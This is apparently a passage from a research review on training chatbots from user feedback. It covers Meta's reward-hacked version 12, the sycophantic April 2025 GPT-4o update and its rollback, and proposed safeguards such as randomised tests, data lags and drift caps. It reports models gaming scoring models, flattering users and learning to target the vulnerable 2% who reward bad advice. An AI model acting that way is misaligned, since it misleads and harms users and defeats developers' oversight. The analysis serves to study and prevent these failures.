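Version 12 was the exception. The model that scored replies during training rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from Meta's internal testers. Meta's measure of how deeply real users engaged then fell by 2.9%, so the high score had come from exploiting the scoring model.

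The team also found that predicted user reactions were too easy to exploit when used directly as a reward. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to a useful clarifying question. The team therefore relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences and used the predicted reactions only to help select training examples.

In one of their smaller experiments, the model's style drifted without any reward for the change. The team hid emojis from the scoring model, so using them could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier replies in the conversations it trained on. An old model's habits can therefore pass into a new one through saved conversations, even if users' tastes stay the same.

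Other researchers have tried training models on users' replies, with mixed success. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear improvements from training on a fixed set of real conversations and predicts major gains from a model that keeps updating. Because the dataset was fixed, the experiments could not show how the updated model would affect the next conversations.

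### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback came from an ordinary batched release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

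This danger was known before the update. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on people's preferences strengthened some kinds of flattery. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. The new model generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company released it.

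*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the company chose this version. Engineers had made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

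The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model praised bad ideas and, OpenAI says, encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, offer volunteers an early trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates.

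OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might reduce flattery, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But like any long-term reward, it would also give the model credit for changing its users in the meantime. It would be safer for people to monitor long-term satisfaction for signs of problems than to make it part of the reward.

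The episode shows that batching does not correct a bad training signal. If people rate flattering answers higher, a model trained on their ratings can still learn to flatter, even if the developer collects the ratings slowly and shuffles them. Choosing HH partly because people returned to it daily also let users' reactions influence the release, even though the weights stayed fixed during the test.

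Separate releases made the problem easier to notice and reverse. Users could compare Friday's model with the one they had used on Wednesday, and OpenAI had a saved version to restore. Users might have been slower to notice the same change if it had come in fifty small steps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but it had not caused a comparable backlash. OpenAI did not return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

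The main failure was flattery. People were more likely to return to HH each day, which could mean that they found it pleasant, found it useful or had begun to depend on it. The published accounts do not distinguish between these explanations. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These reports give serious reason to think that chatbots changed some people's beliefs or behaviour. But they have no comparison group, are not limited to the few days when HH was available, and cannot show whether training had rewarded those changes.

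### How to tell whether users have changed

A higher approval rate can come from a better model, a model that has learned to please the same people, or people whose preferences have changed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) includes the third possibility in a mathematical model. Users choose among several outputs, the developer trains the next version on their choices, and the users' preferences gradually move toward what the model produces. Ordinary product data record the combined result of changes in the model and in users' preferences.

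To separate an improvement in the replies from a change in the people rating them, a developer could randomly give some people the new model for three months while others kept the old one. Both groups would then rate the same replies without knowing which model had written them. Suppose the people who kept the old model approve of 50% of its replies and 54% of the new model's, while those who used the new model approve of 60% of the new model's. Of the 10-point difference between 50% and 60%, 4 points reflect how much more people who have not used the new model like its replies, and 6 come from the new model's effect on the people who have.

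Comparing the same users before and after an update would be weaker than a randomised experiment, because news, fashions and new laws also change what people ask for. In a randomised experiment, both groups are exposed to those changes over the same three months. The developer should also follow people who stop using the product. If the new model's critics leave, the remaining users will seem more approving even if nobody has changed their mind.

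Some changes in users are good. *When Both Sides Adapt* cites laboratory experiments in which people learned to write better prompts and used a model less after seeing it make mistakes. A developer would need to look outside the chat to see whether a change was harmful. For an invoicing assistant, it could check which payment terms firms chose when they wrote invoices without help, and whether their clerks still caught errors in the totals. A third group, using a model that the developer updated just as often but never trained on user ratings, would show whether training on the feedback caused the change.

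Averages could hide harm to a small group. If the new model raised approval by 30 points among 2% of its users and had no effect on the others, the overall change would be 0.6 points. With one yes-or-no rating per person, each test group would need about 125,000 people for that change to be three times the standard error. A large chatbot has enough users for this, but a model for a single accounting firm does not.

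Both Meta projects randomly assigned people to different models and compared their reactions to those models. Neither compared how the groups reacted to the same model.

### Older data and unexposed users

Slow retraining limited how often a model's influence could feed back into it through its training data. It also usually kept a reply's later effects from counting toward that reply's score. A developer that wanted faster updates would have to replace both protections deliberately.

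A *fixed lag* could replace the first. The developer might release new weights every day, but train only on user data that was at least two months old. In the earlier invoice example, firms choose 20 days plus half of whatever the assistant suggests, and each new version learns to match them. If *s*(*t*) is the suggestion at time *t* and *L* is the lag, then

*s*(*t*) = 20 + 0.5 *s*(*t* − *L*)

With a two-month lag, the suggestion still moves half of the remaining distance to 40 days every two months, so daily releases cause no faster drift than a release every two months would. The lag slows the drift but doesn't prevent it, and it doesn't correct for flattery already present in the old ratings. The developer would also have to finalize each reply's score soon after the conversation, so that the wait didn't allow the score to reward later effects.

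There is some evidence that delay makes user data less useful. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on recent prompts and on prompts from users of earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth than the other. Their scoring models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices 60.8% of the time on live chats from the 23 September batch, but only 50.3% of the time on the 18 October batch, which is no better than guessing.

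These results suggest that the delay has a drawback, though engagement is a poor measure of it because flattery can raise engagement. The experiment compared model versions rather than delays of a fixed number of months, and it did not measure whether older data reduced changes in users. A developer could reduce the drawback by delaying only the data on users' reactions and training on new laws or software documentation immediately.

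A *never-exposed group*, whose members keep an older model, would be more useful for detecting drift. The developer would compare them with everyone else at regular intervals. If the developer also collected user feedback only from this group, that feedback could not directly reflect the updated model's effect on its own users. The new model would still influence the group indirectly, because members would read text it had written and deal with firms that used it.

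A group kept on the old model would have a worse product, perhaps for years, and the developer would have to keep that model running. Feedback on the old model's replies would also become less relevant as the new one changed. Meta's control groups only partly resemble such a group. Each received about 10% of traffic and kept the current version for a week, but its members may already have used many earlier versions.

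### Limits on credit and selection

To replace the second protection, a developer could limit *credit to one exchange* by scoring each reply only on the user's immediate reaction to it. A model could then gain nothing in training from making a user easier to please later. Meta already uses a similar method, in which Nie and colleagues keep a saved conversation's history fixed and train only the final reply.

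A one-exchange limit does not stop flattery or the targeting of vulnerable people. In Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, each conversation had a single reply, and the model still learned to identify the 2% of users who would reward bad advice. The limit should remove the reward for influencing a later rating in the smoking example, but they did not test that change. In conversations of up to 10 steps, they did not see much more harm than in those with one or two. They suspect that training was too unstable for the model to exploit the longer horizon, so this is weak evidence that long horizons are safe.

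Limiting credit to one exchange can also make a model less useful. A clarifying question may not be rewarded until the answer that follows it, so the limit discourages questions. Han and colleagues scored replies one at a time, and their trained models asked fewer follow-up questions. Agents that work for days need feedback on the finished job. A reasonable compromise would be to give credit across one job but not across a customer's later jobs.

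*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) offers another way to assign credit without a long delay, a form of self-distillation in which a user's complaint replaces the worked example. If a user complains that she asked for only "yes" or "no", the model can learn from that without waiting to see whether she returns. But a model could also learn to avoid complaints by discouraging criticism.

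A developer could also *stop choosing checkpoints by long-run retention*. This would block the selection effect found in the 2020 game and would have removed one reason for choosing HH. The toy experiments test the mechanism directly, but neither OpenAI nor Meta has described comparing products chosen with and without retention data.

Companies would find this hard to give up, because people also return to products that help them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

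A company could remove retention from its final tests and still train for something that predicts it. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to return. In their data, a 10-point increase in the share of replies with hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. Choosing versions by correct answers, completed jobs and experts' judgements would tie the choice less closely to retention, though it might produce a less popular product. The developer could still watch retention for sudden drops, as long as it did not choose between acceptable versions by how often users returned.

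### Drift limits and rollback

A *drift limit* restricts how far an update can move the model. After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues decided that a new version should outscore its predecessor on their scoring model no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The next three versions improved engagement again. These results suggest that the cap may help prevent reward hacking, but the team also made other changes and did not test the same version with and without the cap.

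The cap limits the change in each release but not the total change. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1. If eight releases each gained that much on the same scale, the scoring model's preference for the last release over the model from before the first would have odds of 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1, which is a 96% preference. To limit cumulative drift, a developer would also have to compare every version with one fixed checkpoint.

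Han and colleagues penalised movement away from the original model, but their model still produced unwanted goodbyes, so a mild penalty is not enough. A stricter penalty would leave less room for useful learning. Even a small change in a model can matter to its users. For example, replacing "30" with "45" in an invoice's payment terms moves the due date by 15 days. Limits on how far a model can move from the original therefore cannot replace measurements of the people who use it.

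*Rollback* is the only one of these measures that a company has publicly used against a model that flattered its users on this scale. OpenAI removed HH within a few days, but rollback works only after someone has noticed a problem. It also discards any real improvements in the withdrawn version. With hourly updates, the developer would have to keep many old checkpoints and work out which ones predate the problem.

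Restoring a model's old weights does not undo the newer version's effects on users. Some became attached to GPT-4o and objected when OpenAI planned to retire it in February 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day. A withdrawn model's conversations also remain in the company's logs. Unless the developer removes or labels them, the next version may train on the answers that made the rollback necessary and on the high ratings users gave them.
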